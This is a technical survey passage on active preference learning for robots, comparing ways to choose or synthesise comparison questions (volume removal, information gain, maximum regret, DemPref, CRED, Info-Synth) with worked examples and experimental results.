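A program that chooses from a pool can only ask about motions already in it. Biyik and colleagues generated their pool by taking random actions from a fixed starting state, and random actions rarely produce a deliberate manoeuvre. Suppose a smooth overtaking move in Driver requires each of a trajectory's ten action values to fall within a particular third of its range. About one random trajectory in 59,000 would meet this condition. A pool of 500,000 pairs, or a million trajectories, would include around 17 of them, but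 almost certainly no pair that compares this move with another equally rare one. For the Fetch arm, which has 133 action values per trajectory, the chance of meeting the same condition is about one in 10⁶³.

Biyik and colleagues argue that this matters little because the pool does not need to contain successful trajectories. A person comparing two bad throws still reveals how much they value height relative to distance. The questions do need to "cover the feature space well", and on the linear system random actions do this by design.

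In other tasks, a feature may vary only in rare trajectories. If nearly every random throw lands far from both baskets, closeness to a basket is almost the same in both trajectories of every pair. Its entry in ψ is always near zero, so no question from the pool can reveal its weight accurately. Enlarging the pool helps only slowly, because a motion that occurs once in a million trajectories is just as rare in a larger pool. A successful search could construct such a motion directly, although the search did poorly on Tosser.

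Random trajectories can also be hard to judge because nobody would want a robot to move that way. The search has a similar problem. Katz and colleagues point out that choosing questions only for their information does nothing to make the trajectories realistic, and they show a driving question in which both options are unrealistic. With a pool, an engineer can inspect the trajectories and remove unsafe or absurd ones before asking people to compare any.

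A planner, a program that searches for good actions, can produce a better pool. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes a planner that starts with varied action sequences and improves them over several rounds, using a learned model to predict the resulting motion. The pool includes trajectories from every round because those from the last round alone would be too similar for people to compare reliably. Earlier rounds add variety, including some poor attempts.

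El Hasnaouy and colleagues needed only 280 pairs for a system of three masses joined by springs. They generated the trajectories with ten controllers, each designed to bring the masses to rest with its own random priorities. Their program scores each pair by multiplying the uncertainty of the answer by a measure of variety. This measure includes the difference between the two trajectories, because an identical pair has a maximally uncertain answer and could otherwise score highly.

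They also tested a method that creates new questions during training. It picks a starting state far from the earlier ones, then compares the motions produced by the latest learned controller and another controller. Both methods began with 20 answered questions and asked 20 more. The researchers then compared each method's controller with one trained on all 300 available answers, using 200 new starting states. The pool-based controller beat it from 101 of these states and the one trained on new questions beat it from 98, so 40 answers were about as good as 300 for both methods. The preferences came from a formula based mainly on how quickly the masses settled, and the researchers also used that formula to pick the better of two controllers after each update. With a real person, picking the better controller would have required additional questions.

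A program can also combine the two approaches by first calculating the best question and then finding a similar one in the pool. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, do this for a different model of preference, in which a person likes an item more the closer it is to some ideal point. In this model, the two items in the best question lie on opposite sides of the current estimate of that point, along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, so the program only has to search for the distance between them.

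Matching each ideal item to its nearest neighbour in the pool can produce a poor pair, because the two substitutes may no longer lie on opposite sides of the estimate. One of Nadagouda and colleagues' methods compares whole pairs instead, using a distance that reflects how much information a mismatch would lose. It keeps a small fraction of the pool and calculates exact scores only for those pairs. With four features and 1,000 samples, keeping one per cent of 500,000 pairs would take about 28 million operations by their formula, instead of two billion. Applying this to robot trajectories would require a similar shortcut for finding the ideal ψ, and the pool would still need to contain a pair close to it.

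Bıyık and colleagues' APReL library chooses questions from prepared trajectories by default. A researcher supplies a simulated task and a function that computes the features, and can then combine different kinds of questions, models of how people answer and ways of scoring questions. The library includes the determinantal method and the four simpler batch methods. Reusing prepared trajectories can save a great deal of simulation, because 1,000 trajectories from the same starting state can form 499,500 pairs. Those pairs still show only 1,000 motions, so the choice of trajectories matters even more. When a scoring method needs the best trajectory for some set of weights, the library picks the best one in the prepared set instead of running a planner. That trajectory may be far from the best the robot could do.

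## Measures of a question's value other than volume removed

Scoring every pair in a large pool helps only if the score reflects how useful a question is. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under the usual model of how people answer, volume removed gives the highest possible score to a question that shows the same trajectory twice, even though the answer would reveal nothing. They proposed scoring questions by information gain instead. Other researchers have since proposed scores that depend on how the robot would behave.

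### Why identical trajectories get the top score

Suppose a question offers K trajectories, and let p_q be the probability that the person picks option q, averaged over the belief. If the answer probabilities sum to one for every w, that answer removes a volume of 1 − p_q. The expected volume removed is therefore

Σ p_q (1 − p_q) = 1 − Σ p_q²

When several numbers sum to one, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The expected volume can therefore never exceed 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for a two-way question. If all the trajectories are identical, they have the same reward under every w, so each answer has a probability of 1/K and the question reaches this limit. Yet the answer multiplies the probability of every candidate by the same number, and rescaling brings back exactly the old belief. (The published proof squares the probabilities before averaging them over the belief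 instead of afterwards, but the limit is the same.)

Any question whose two answers are equally likely on average scores 0.5, the same as the identical pair. Some of these questions are informative and others are nearly useless. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

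The 2017 method nevertheless learned well in many tests. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to its search usually stopping at a local maximum, where the question may be more informative than the useless one at the global maximum. If they are right, a better search could make the method worse. Choosing questions from a pool could also lead to uninformative ones. Two random trajectories are unlikely to be identical, but a pool of 500,000 pairs will contain many whose rewards are nearly equal.

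The failure also depends on the formula for people's answers. The 2019 paper does not include the following check. Identical trajectories have ψ = 0, so the replacement formula, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), gives both answers the value 1 for every w. Neither answer removes any volume, and the question gets the lowest possible score instead of the highest. The proof no longer applies because it requires the two values to sum to 1, and for a tie they sum to 2.

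The table compares the scores in the earlier example, where the four candidates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The volume given for each question is the smaller of the volumes that its two possible answers would remove.

| ψ | Volume, logistic formula | Volume, replacement formula | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| (0.2, −0.2) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.004 bits |
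| (2, −2) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 bits |
| (4, −4) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 bits |
| (2, 2) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 bits |

The logistic score gives the first four questions the same value, while the replacement formula ranks them in the same order as information gain. A program that uses the replacement formula for scoring as well as for sampling therefore avoids identical pairs. Bıyık and colleagues define volume removal with probabilities that sum to one, so their comparison of volume removal with information gain does not show how well such a program would perform.

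### The program's uncertainty minus the person's

Information gain measures uncertainty by entropy, H, which for a two-way choice is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The gain is the expected fall in the entropy of w after an answer q:

I = H(w) − E[H(w | q)] = E[log₂ (p(w | q) / p(w))]

Calculating the entropy of a belief over continuous weights is awkward. But by Bayes' rule, p(w | q) / p(w) equals P(q | w) / P(q), where P(q) is the probability of the answer averaged over the belief. Substituting this gives

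I = E[log₂ (P(q | w) / P(q))] = H(q) − E[H(q | w)]

The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be if the program knew w, averaged over the program's belief about w. A good question has an answer that the program cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

For ψ = (2, −2), the person picks A with probability 0.88, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.12 under the four candidates, respectively. These average 0.5, so the program's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The person's uncertainty is 0.53 bits under the first and last candidates and 0.97 bits under the other two, an average of 0.75 bits. The gain is the difference between the program's uncertainty and this average, 0.25 bits. With identical trajectories, both uncertainties are 1 bit and the gain is 0.

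The program estimates the gain from M weight samples:

I ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_m P(q | w_m) log₂ (P(q | w_m) / P̄(q))

Here P̄(q) is the average of P(q | w_m) over the samples. With 1,000 samples and two answers, the program computes 2,000 probabilities, as it does for volume removed, so the amount of computation is of the same order. The new score does not reduce the time spent on sampling, simulation and search, so it shortens a session mainly by reducing the number of questions.

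The preference for easy questions comes entirely from the model of the person, in which a question's difficulty depends only on the reward gap. Bıyık and colleagues say their approach is limited mainly by the accuracy of this model.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four tasks: an artificial linear system, driving, tossing and a simulated Fetch arm. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors, and the simulated people made mistakes according to the logistic formula. Choosing questions by information gain raised alignment faster on all four tasks.

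The simulated people also made fewer mistakes with information gain, especially on the early questions. Volume removal led to more wrong answers than random questions did, which fits the theorem, since choosing questions only for their unpredictable answers will produce many near-ties. The main tests chose questions from a pool, so volume removal could not benefit from a search that stopped at a local peak. But information gain still did better when the researchers repeated the comparison on three of the tasks with a continuous search.

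Fifteen people then answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch arm. In each task they answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each method, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each one. Participants rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. With these questions, they were also less likely to say that they could not tell the two trajectories apart, and this difference was significant for driving and tossing.

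After answering the driving and tossing questions, participants watched two more trajectories, each optimised for the weights that one of the methods had learned. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. This is the most useful of the results because it concerns what the robot does, not only how the questions feel. However, participants expressed this preference by rating their agreement with a statement that the information-gain trajectory suited them better, and people tend to agree with statements. The researchers had also asked everyone to rank the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, which may have made the questions easier than they would be for an owner who had not done this.

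*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) still describes information gain as the state of the art for rewards with few parameters.

A question can be easy to answer and still not show people what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) reports that people learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen only for their information than from random questions. When questions were chosen only to reveal that progress, the robot learned no more than it did from random ones. The researchers combined the two goals in one score, which let the robot learn efficiently while showing people what it had learned.

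### Letting people answer "about equal"

A person who sees no difference between two trajectories has to guess if the only options are A and B. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", with a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that the person notices:

P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) P(A | w) P(B | w)

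The three probabilities sum to one, and when δ is 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary logistic one. With δ = 1, a person facing a tie answers "about equal" 46 per cent of the time. If A's reward is higher by 2, they pick A 73 per cent of the time and "about equal" 22 per cent. An "about equal" answer is informative because it raises the probability of weights for which w·ψ is close to zero.

It also prevents a pair of identical trajectories from getting the top score. With three answers, the expected volume removed is at most 2/3, and it reaches 2/3 only when all three answers are equally likely on average. In the four-candidate example with δ = 1, identical trajectories score 0.64 and ψ = (2, −2) scores 0.67. The useless question scores only slightly lower, so volume removal still gives high scores to many poor questions.

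In the simulations, offering "about equal" as a third answer reduced mistakes under both scores and greatly improved volume removal, though information gain still performed better. To find out why, Bıyık and colleagues ran a version that discarded every "about equal" reply. Learning became slower for driving, tossing and the Fetch arm, so the replies were useful for more than preventing bad guesses. The option still helped when the program had to learn δ. The studies with real people offered only A and B, so they did not test whether people use the third answer as the formula predicts.

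### When to stop asking

Each question takes a person's time, and eventually another answer is not worth that time. Bıyık and colleagues assign every question a cost c(Q), measured on the same scale as the information I(Q), and choose the question with the largest I(Q) − c(Q). The program stops when this difference is negative for every question. The cost could reflect how long the question takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret. A designer could also include the time needed to compute the question, so that a slow search would end the session sooner.

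The proof that this is the best time to stop relies on diminishing returns. Later answers partly repeat the information in earlier ones, so a list of questions yields at most the sum of what each would yield if asked now. If every question would yield less than its cost, any list of them would too.

This argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but the program can choose each question after seeing the previous answer. Suppose there are two equally common types of people. Each type has its own question that settles what the person wants, but people of the other type answer it at random. Asked first, either question yields 0.50 bits. A third question identifies the person's type with 88 per cent reliability and yields 0.47 bits. If every question costs 0.55 bits, the rule stops immediately. But if the program first asks about the type and then asks the question that suits the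 likelier one, it gains 0.47 + 0.88 = 1.35 bits at a cost of 1.10. Four weight vectors over three features are enough to create this situation under the logistic formula. The rule can therefore stop too early, though such cases may be rare when many questions are available.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that greedily choosing the most informative question each time has a guarantee like the one for volume removal. In the 2020 journal version, they say that information gain has no such guarantee, because its diminishing returns do not hold when questions depend on earlier answers. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, had already shown that a greedy rule can be nearly optimal when answers are error-free and very poor when they are noisy. They designed a different greedy score that has a guarantee even with noisy answers.

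Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule on 100 simulated people per task. It ended sessions close to the point where the total information minus the total cost was highest. They tried a fixed cost per question and a cost that favoured pairs differing mainly in one feature. To set the cost level, they looked for the point where alignment stopped improving in 100 other simulated people. A designer can't do that with real people, and would have to decide how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth.

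### Maximum regret

Volume removed and information gain both reward learning about w, even when the new knowledge would not change what the robot does. Wilde and colleagues therefore proposed scoring questions by regret, the loss a person suffers if the robot plans with the wrong weights. Let ξ_w be the best trajectory under w. The program looks for the two weight vectors, w and w′, that maximise

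p(w) p(w′) [R_w(ξ_w) − R_w(ξ_w′) + R_w′(ξ_w′) − R_w′(ξ_w)]

and asks the person to compare ξ_w with ξ_w′. The bracket adds up the losses from the two possible mistakes, planning for w′ when w is correct and the reverse. The probabilities in front keep the program from asking about weights that earlier answers have made unlikely. (This is the version that Ellis and colleagues give. Wilde and colleagues originally measured the loss as a ratio of costs.)

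Suppose that in the four-candidate example the robot can reach any combination of speed and distance on a circle of radius 2, so the best trajectory for w has the features 2w. Confusing (1, 0) with (0, 1) gives a total loss of 4, while confusing (0.8, 0.6) with (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.16. The program therefore compares the best trajectories for (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose features differ by (2, −2). If the person picks A, the best trajectory for (1, 0), the logistic formula lowers the probability of (0, 1) to 0.06. The next question then compares (1, 0) with (0.6, 0.8), because confusing them gives a smaller loss but is more plausible.

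This approach requires extra planning because the program must find the best trajectory for every weight vector it considers. Wilde and colleagues sampled 200 weight vectors and computed a path for each, which gave 40,000 ordered pairs to score. The best path for a given weight vector does not depend on the person's answers, so the program can compute the paths before the session and avoid a search between questions. However, it has to plan again for every new starting point or destination. As the answers accumulate, fewer of the 200 sampled vectors also remain plausible. In driving, the optimiser sometimes returned poor paths, and the researchers had to check its results against a table of precomputed paths.

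They compared maximum regret with information gain over ten questions, repeating each experiment 200 times with simulated people. In ordinary driving, with four features, the two methods led to equally good behaviour, although information gain learned the weights more accurately. With extra driving features, maximum regret produced a path very close to the best one in about three quarters of trials by the eighth question, while the median path from information gain was still about 5 per cent worse than the best after ten questions. Maximum regret had a larger advantage for the mobile robot with 19 features.

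Maximum regret also produced easy questions, although it does not optimize for ease. In ordinary driving, the simulated people answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for information gain. Each of the two paths in a question is the best one for some plausible person, so their rewards usually differ clearly. Wilde and colleagues had not yet tried the method with real people.

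Maximum regret can compare only trajectories that might be the best, but other trajectories are sometimes more useful to ask about. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) first find the two plausible policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then ask the question that gives the most information about that difference. In their example, a robot collects food for someone and has two plausible routes. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, while a method that tried to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

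Fewer measures come with a guarantee about behaviour. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an information-gain score with a bound on regret, the first such score in its setting. But the method learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and the experiments used only small grid worlds.

### A score for any definition of "similar enough"

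Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide what the robot needs to get right. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two rewards are in the respect that matters, such as whether they rank trajectories in the same order. The program then picks the question after which two weight vectors drawn from the new belief should be most similar:

max over Q of Σ_q E[P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(q)

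The average is over pairs w and w′ drawn independently from the current belief. After answer q, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each vector by P(q | w) / P(q), so the expected similarity of a pair has P(q)² in the denominator. Weighting this by P(q), the probability of the answer, cancels one factor. The program can therefore score every question with samples from the current belief, without sampling from a new belief for each possible answer.

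Suppose the robot would behave one way under (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and another way under (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Let f be 1 if two candidates lead to the same behaviour and 0 if they don't. Before any answer, the expected similarity is 0.5. The information gain is higher for ψ = (3, −6), at 0.55 bits, than for ψ = (4, −4), at 0.49. But (3, −6) mainly separates (1, 0) from the other three candidates, and part of that information doesn't affect what the robot does. The expected similarity is 0.69 after (3, −6) and 0.73 after (4, −4), so (4, −4) is the better question by Ellis and colleagues' score.

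They tried three versions of f. One measures how well each reward predicts the answers that the other implies for a chosen set of questions. Another compares the probabilities that the two rewards assign to a list of trajectories. The third uses EPIC distance, an existing measure that ignores reward differences that cannot affect the best policy. Information gain is also a special case, with f equal to the logarithm of the new belief at w.

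The method needs a planner only if f requires one, but it scores pairs of weight vectors instead of single vectors. With 100 samples there are 10,000 ordered pairs, so scoring a pool of 500,000 two-way questions would take about 10¹⁰ multiplications, roughly a hundred times the work for information gain. The values of f do not depend on the question, so the program needs to calculate them only once per belief.

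All three of Ellis and colleagues' experiments learned a reward in one setting and used it in another. In an artificial task with 15 features, the distribution of ten features changed between the two settings. In a simulated feeding task, the program learned a reward for where to hold a spoon with one model of robot arm, then used it on another model. In the third task, the program learned a reward for writing quality from comparisons of posts on an online veterinary forum and was tested on posts from a philosophy forum. Their score beat information gain in all three tasks, by up to 85 per cent.

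Changing the setting favours their method, because f can include examples from the new setting, while information gain does not depend on where the robot will use the reward. The experiments do not show how large the advantage would be if the setting stayed the same. The answers also came from simulated people. Even in the writing task, which used real posts, the researchers generated the preferences at random. Choosing f was not always straightforward either. In the writing task, the version based on predicting answers beat the version based on trajectory probabilities even when the researchers judged both by trajectory probabilities.

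## Building questions from demonstrations and candidate rewards

A program that starts with a uniform belief uses its first questions to rule out weights that hardly anyone has, such as those that reward crashing. It also has to look for questions among all the trajectories the robot could follow, most of which nobody would want. Several methods avoid some of this work by using a demonstration or a list of plausible rewards to narrow the search. Asking people why they chose a trajectory can also make each answer more informative.

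### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues call their combination of demonstrations and comparisons DemPref. The person first shows the robot what to do, and the program uses this to form its initial belief about the weights. It treats the demonstration as a noisy attempt at the best possible motion:

p(w | ξ_D) ∝ exp(β_D w·φ(ξ_D))

Here ξ_D is the demonstrated trajectory, w lies in the unit ball, and β_D sets the person's assumed skill. If there are several demonstrations, the program adds up their features.

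In the earlier example, the candidates (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) are weights on speed and distance from other cars. Suppose the person demonstrates a drive with features (2, 0.5), and β_D is 1. Before the program has asked anything, the candidates' probabilities change from 0.25 each to 0.36, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.08. Three such demonstrations would give 0.49, 0.36, 0.15 and 0.005. If the person cares only about distance and drove fast through clumsiness, the program would start by almost ruling out their true weights.

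This update takes very little computation. The logarithm of the formula is linear in w, so the belief keeps its single peak, and the sampler only has to add one term. However, the formula omits the denominator of an exact probability, which is the sum of the same exponential over every motion the person could have shown. That sum changes with w, so without it, a fast demonstration raises the weight on speed even if every possible motion was equally fast.

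In simulations, Palan and colleagues compared DemPref with the 2017 method, which starts from a uniform belief. To match the alignment that DemPref reached with one demonstration and ten questions, the 2017 method needed 30 questions for driving, 35 for Lunar Lander and 20 for a reaching task with the Fetch arm. At the 45 seconds per question that Palan and colleagues reported for the real arm, asking ten fewer questions would save seven and a half minutes of computing. However, the simulated demonstrations came from an optimiser with access to the true reward, and a person at a keyboard would probably give worse ones.

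Three demonstrations worked better than one for Lunar Lander and, early on, for driving, but worse for the Fetch arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the arm result to lower-quality demonstrations, which concentrated the belief on the wrong rewards. They used one demonstration from then on.

An extension called Iterated Correction also includes the demonstration in the questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one takes its place in the next question. The search for new trajectories can stop at a pair that gives the program little information, so this third option ensures that at least one trajectory resembles what the person wants.

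The program models a ranking by applying the usual choice formula twice, first to the choice of the best of three trajectories and then to the choice of the better of the remaining two. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person ranks them correctly with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. There are six possible rankings, so a ranking can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for naming the best of three. In a separate simulation, the program learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five.

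Iterated Correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. For driving, it needed ten questions to reach a level of alignment that took far more than 25 without it. With a good demonstration, it needed ten questions instead of about 20. Palan and colleagues explain that volume removal favours trajectories unlike the stored one, so the program rarely proposes small improvements to a motion that is already good. Ranking three motions is more work than choosing between two, so the person's effort falls by less than the number of questions does.

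The study with 15 people and a real Fetch arm did not use Iterated Correction. Training the robot took each person about 30 minutes. Participants significantly preferred DemPref for training a robot, despite complaints about its speed. One participant had trouble working out what they were being asked to compare. The study compared DemPref with demonstrations alone, so it does not show how much adding a demonstration improved on comparisons alone.

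Bıyık and colleagues prove, in the 2020 journal version of DemPref, that collecting demonstrations before asking questions gives the most information. The program chooses its questions based on what it has already learned, so having the demonstrations first lets it choose better questions. Delaying the demonstrations gains nothing, because they don't depend on what the program has learned. The journal version also replaces volume removal with information gain.

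### Asking for the reason as well

Basu and colleagues, in their work on richer guidance, keep the comparison but add a second question, asking which feature was most responsible for the preference. They model the person's answer as

P(j | w) = exp(β w_j |ψ_j|) / Σ_i exp(β w_i |ψ_i|)

where ψ_j is the difference between the trajectories in feature j. People are most likely to name a feature that matters to them and differs a lot between the two motions. The formula uses w_j itself and not its size, so it suits features for which more is better. A feature that the person strongly dislikes would have a negative weight, and the formula would make it the least likely answer.

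The second question can make a poor pair useful. With ψ = (2, 2), trajectory A is better in both respects and all four candidates in the example rank it higher, so the comparison provides only about 0.01 bits of information. But with β = 1, the probability that a person would name speed as the reason is 0.88, 0.60, 0.40 or 0.12, depending on which candidate is correct. The reason provides 0.25 bits, as much as the comparison with ψ = (2, −2). The program therefore depends less on finding two trajectories that trade one feature against another.

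Basu and colleagues also avoided searching for trajectories during the session. They drew random reward functions for a driving task with seven features, discarded those that encouraged behavior such as crashing, and kept 19. From these rewards and 40 road situations, they prepared about 7,000 questions, using only trajectories that were optimal for some reward. Nineteen rewards give 171 pairs per situation, or 6,840 across all 40, which would explain the number of questions. A planner would need to compute only 760 trajectories to produce them.

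They simulated people with 20 different sets of true weights and asked up to 40 questions. Adding the reason led to more accurate weights and less regret, whether or not the simulated people made mistakes. In the pilot study, real people had compared trajectories more accurately when they also gave reasons. Simulated people who make no mistakes can't become more accurate, so the reason evidently helps even without that effect.

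Letting people answer "I don't know" to the second question also helped. In a test with one true reward, it raised the probability of weights close to the true ones from about 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the program also tried to predict this reply in choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.23. A more accurate model of people should normally improve learning, but Basu and colleagues suspected that this one interacted badly with volume removal.

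Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new road situations, they compared the best trajectories under the two learned rewards, and 74 per cent of the time they chose the trajectory from the reward learned with reasons. They also rated it as safer and more efficient, and said the second question was useful. But 20 questions with reasons require 40 answers, so although people taught more per question, they may not have taught more per minute. The approach also needs features that people can recognise and name, which rules out many features learned by neural networks.

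### Planning for candidate rewards

The pool of 7,000 questions is fixed, while the belief changes with every answer. *CRED* describes a method that plans new trajectories for whichever rewards are still plausible. Before each question, the program

1. draws weight vectors from the belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions,
2. plans the best trajectory for each of them,
3. calculates the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair, and
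4. repeats steps 2 and 3 in other environments, then asks about the best pair it has found.

CRED replaces one hard search with several easier ones. The 2017 method adjusts two trajectories together to make the person's answer informative. CRED's planner adjusts one trajectory at a time to maximise a known reward, which is a standard planning problem. Ten weight vectors produce ten trajectories, leaving only 45 pairs to score. Maximum regret also compares the best trajectories for different weights, but it works in a single environment.

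Varying the environment matters because some weights have no effect in some environments. If a delivery robot has no route across grass, comparing its routes cannot show how much the person minds grass. The program can instead generate a street map in which the shortest route crosses grass and ask the person to compare routes on it. It chooses which maps to try using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the information gains found so far, then tries the map with the highest sum of predicted gain and a bonus for uncertainty.

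The researchers tested the method with ten simulated people on Lunar Lander, a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and a delivery robot. The program varied the wind, the positions of the objects and the street surfaces. They measured the correlation between true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. It reached 0.998 for Lunar Lander, 0.979 for the robot arm and 0.906 for the delivery robot, and passed 0.95 within four questions for Lunar Lander and ten for the arm. The correlation levelled off at about 0.6 for a method that built questions around its current best guess of the reward.

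An earlier version by Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. They taught a program about terrain on a 15-by-15 grid and about delivery routes on an invented network of nine junctions and 12 streets. They then tested the learned rewards on new grids and a real street map. The table gives the average reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

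| How the program builds questions | New grids | Real street map |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories, fixed environment | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Planned trajectories, fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| Planned trajectories, designed environments | 0.70% | 0.01% |

In a fixed environment, planning for candidate rewards did no better than picking from random trajectories. Results varied widely between simulated people, and only the full method's lead on the grids was statistically significant. Tung and colleagues point out that the random trajectories had more varied features because they did not have to reach the goal. Designing the environments provided that variety with planned routes that still reached the goal.

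In the 2026 simulations, random trajectories in random environments were also the only alternative that CRED did not beat on the delivery task. With real people, CRED did better on that task, with a median correlation of 0.78 compared with 0.57 for random trajectories. The 25 participants answered six questions per method for each task and found CRED's questions significantly easier, rating their ease at 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5. Comparisons between aimless routes may be very informative when an error-free simulated person answers them but still be hard for a real person to judge.

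Neither version reports computing times or compares the method with the direct search over actions that it is meant to replace. *CRED* lists computational complexity as a limitation, and Tung and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy for each sampled reward can take a long time.

### Questions made of a few numbers

Synthesizing a question takes much less computation if it requires choosing only a few numbers. Nadagouda and colleagues use their method, Info-Synth, to tune a controller, the rule that turns a robot's errors into steering and speed commands. Their simulated robot follows a curved path. Three numbers, called gains, set how strongly it corrects for being behind, off to one side or pointing the wrong way. Each question compares the motions that two sets of gains produce, so synthesizing it means choosing six numbers, however long the motions last.

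In their ideal-point model, the probability of a correct choice depends on the ratio of the two options' distances from the person's ideal. With a noise setting of 0.1, a person almost always chooses an option at distance 1 over one at distance 2. If the distances are 10 and 11, they choose correctly only 79 per cent of the time. Two options can therefore be hard to compare because they are nearly the same, or because both are far from what the person wants.

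The program only has to search for the distance between the two options, as explained in the discussion of pools. If the belief is a Gaussian, the program can place the options symmetrically around the mean so that both answers are equally likely, and separate them along the most uncertain direction so that the person's own answer is as clear as possible. A good starting value for each option's distance from the mean is the square root of the total variance, which shrinks as the program learns and brings the options closer together.

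By Nadagouda and colleagues' formula, the number of operations grows with the number of samples times the square of the number of dimensions. With 1,000 samples and four dimensions, that is about 16,000 operations, plus a few thousand for each distance the program tries. Scoring a pool of 500,000 pairs takes two billion. These counts leave out drawing the samples, which both methods require.

Info-Synth followed the path more accurately than random questions and a pool-based method in every plotted tuning experiment, although the pool-based method sometimes came close. A program simulated the person's answers and usually preferred the motion that stayed nearer the path. Its answers depended on the motion itself rather than on ideal points, so the method seems to tolerate a somewhat wrong model of preference. Nobody has shown that it works as well with a human engineer, who might dislike jerky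 steering for reasons that are harder to calculate.

In gain tuning, the program can choose almost any three positive numbers and run the simulator. For a robot arm, even if the program had a shortcut to the ideal features, it would still have to search over hundreds of action values for actions that produce them, and such actions may not exist.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues also let a controller generate the trajectories. Their subject is model predictive control, in which a controller plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It chooses the plan that minimises an objective such as

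σ = x_N·P x_N + Σ (x_i·Q x_i + u_i·R u_i)

Here x_i is the state at step i of the plan, u_i is the action at that step, and the matrices P, Q and R set the penalties for being away from the target and for using force. The person's comparisons determine these matrices, so the controller can use a learned objective without a separate round of training.

In the comparison described earlier, the pool-based and synthesising versions of their method did about as well with 40 answers as a controller trained on 300. Both beat a controller trained on randomly chosen pairs. The table shows how many time steps the three masses took to settle from 200 new starting states.

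| Training data | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 initial pairs and all 280 from the pool | 8.86 | 17 |
| 20 initial pairs and 20 chosen from the pool | 8.48 | 13 |
| 20 initial pairs and 20 synthesised | 9.55 | 19 |

The synthesised questions look weaker here than in the count of wins, where the two versions were almost level, with 101 wins out of 200 for the pool and 98 for synthesis. The simulated person preferred the faster motion and used the peak force only to break ties. Of the 98 wins for synthesis, 61 were ties on speed that the controller won by pushing more gently, compared with 35 of the 101 for the pool. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that their synthesis method does little to explore and can get stuck on one kind of solution. The method does not search for an informative pair. Its main computations are refitting the objective after each answer and running two controllers,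 and they do not report how long these take.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

DemPref builds its initial belief from demonstrations, so the belief includes their mistakes. Someone steering a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may keep the cup upright and away from a laptop but ignore how close it comes to a person. The initial belief would then give fairly high probability to a wrong weight for that distance, and DemPref would use its first questions to correct the error.

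*Asking Smarter Questions* describes a way to correct the belief before asking any questions. The program uses the variation in the demonstrations to find which features the person controlled well and which they neglected, and it uses a language model to identify features irrelevant to the task. It then approximates the belief from the demonstrations by a Gaussian. In this Gaussian, it keeps the estimates for well-controlled features, flattens the belief about neglected features, and holds the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about them.

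The researchers simulated two tasks in which an arm with seven joints carried a utensil or a cup. They compared the edited belief with the unedited one, using ten demonstrations and the same rule for choosing questions, and scored the trajectories that each learned reward ranked highest. Across 20 combinations of neglected features, the edited belief gave an average of 13.0 per cent more reward after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one combination. When the program wrongly classed a well-controlled feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started with a worse belief.

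The program can also ask the person to focus on a feature whose weight is uncertain, such as the distance to the laptop. It then assumes that the answer depends only on that feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. The answers kept increasing the weight on distance to the laptop and gave no information about how to balance it against the other features. Because the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the other weights had to shrink.

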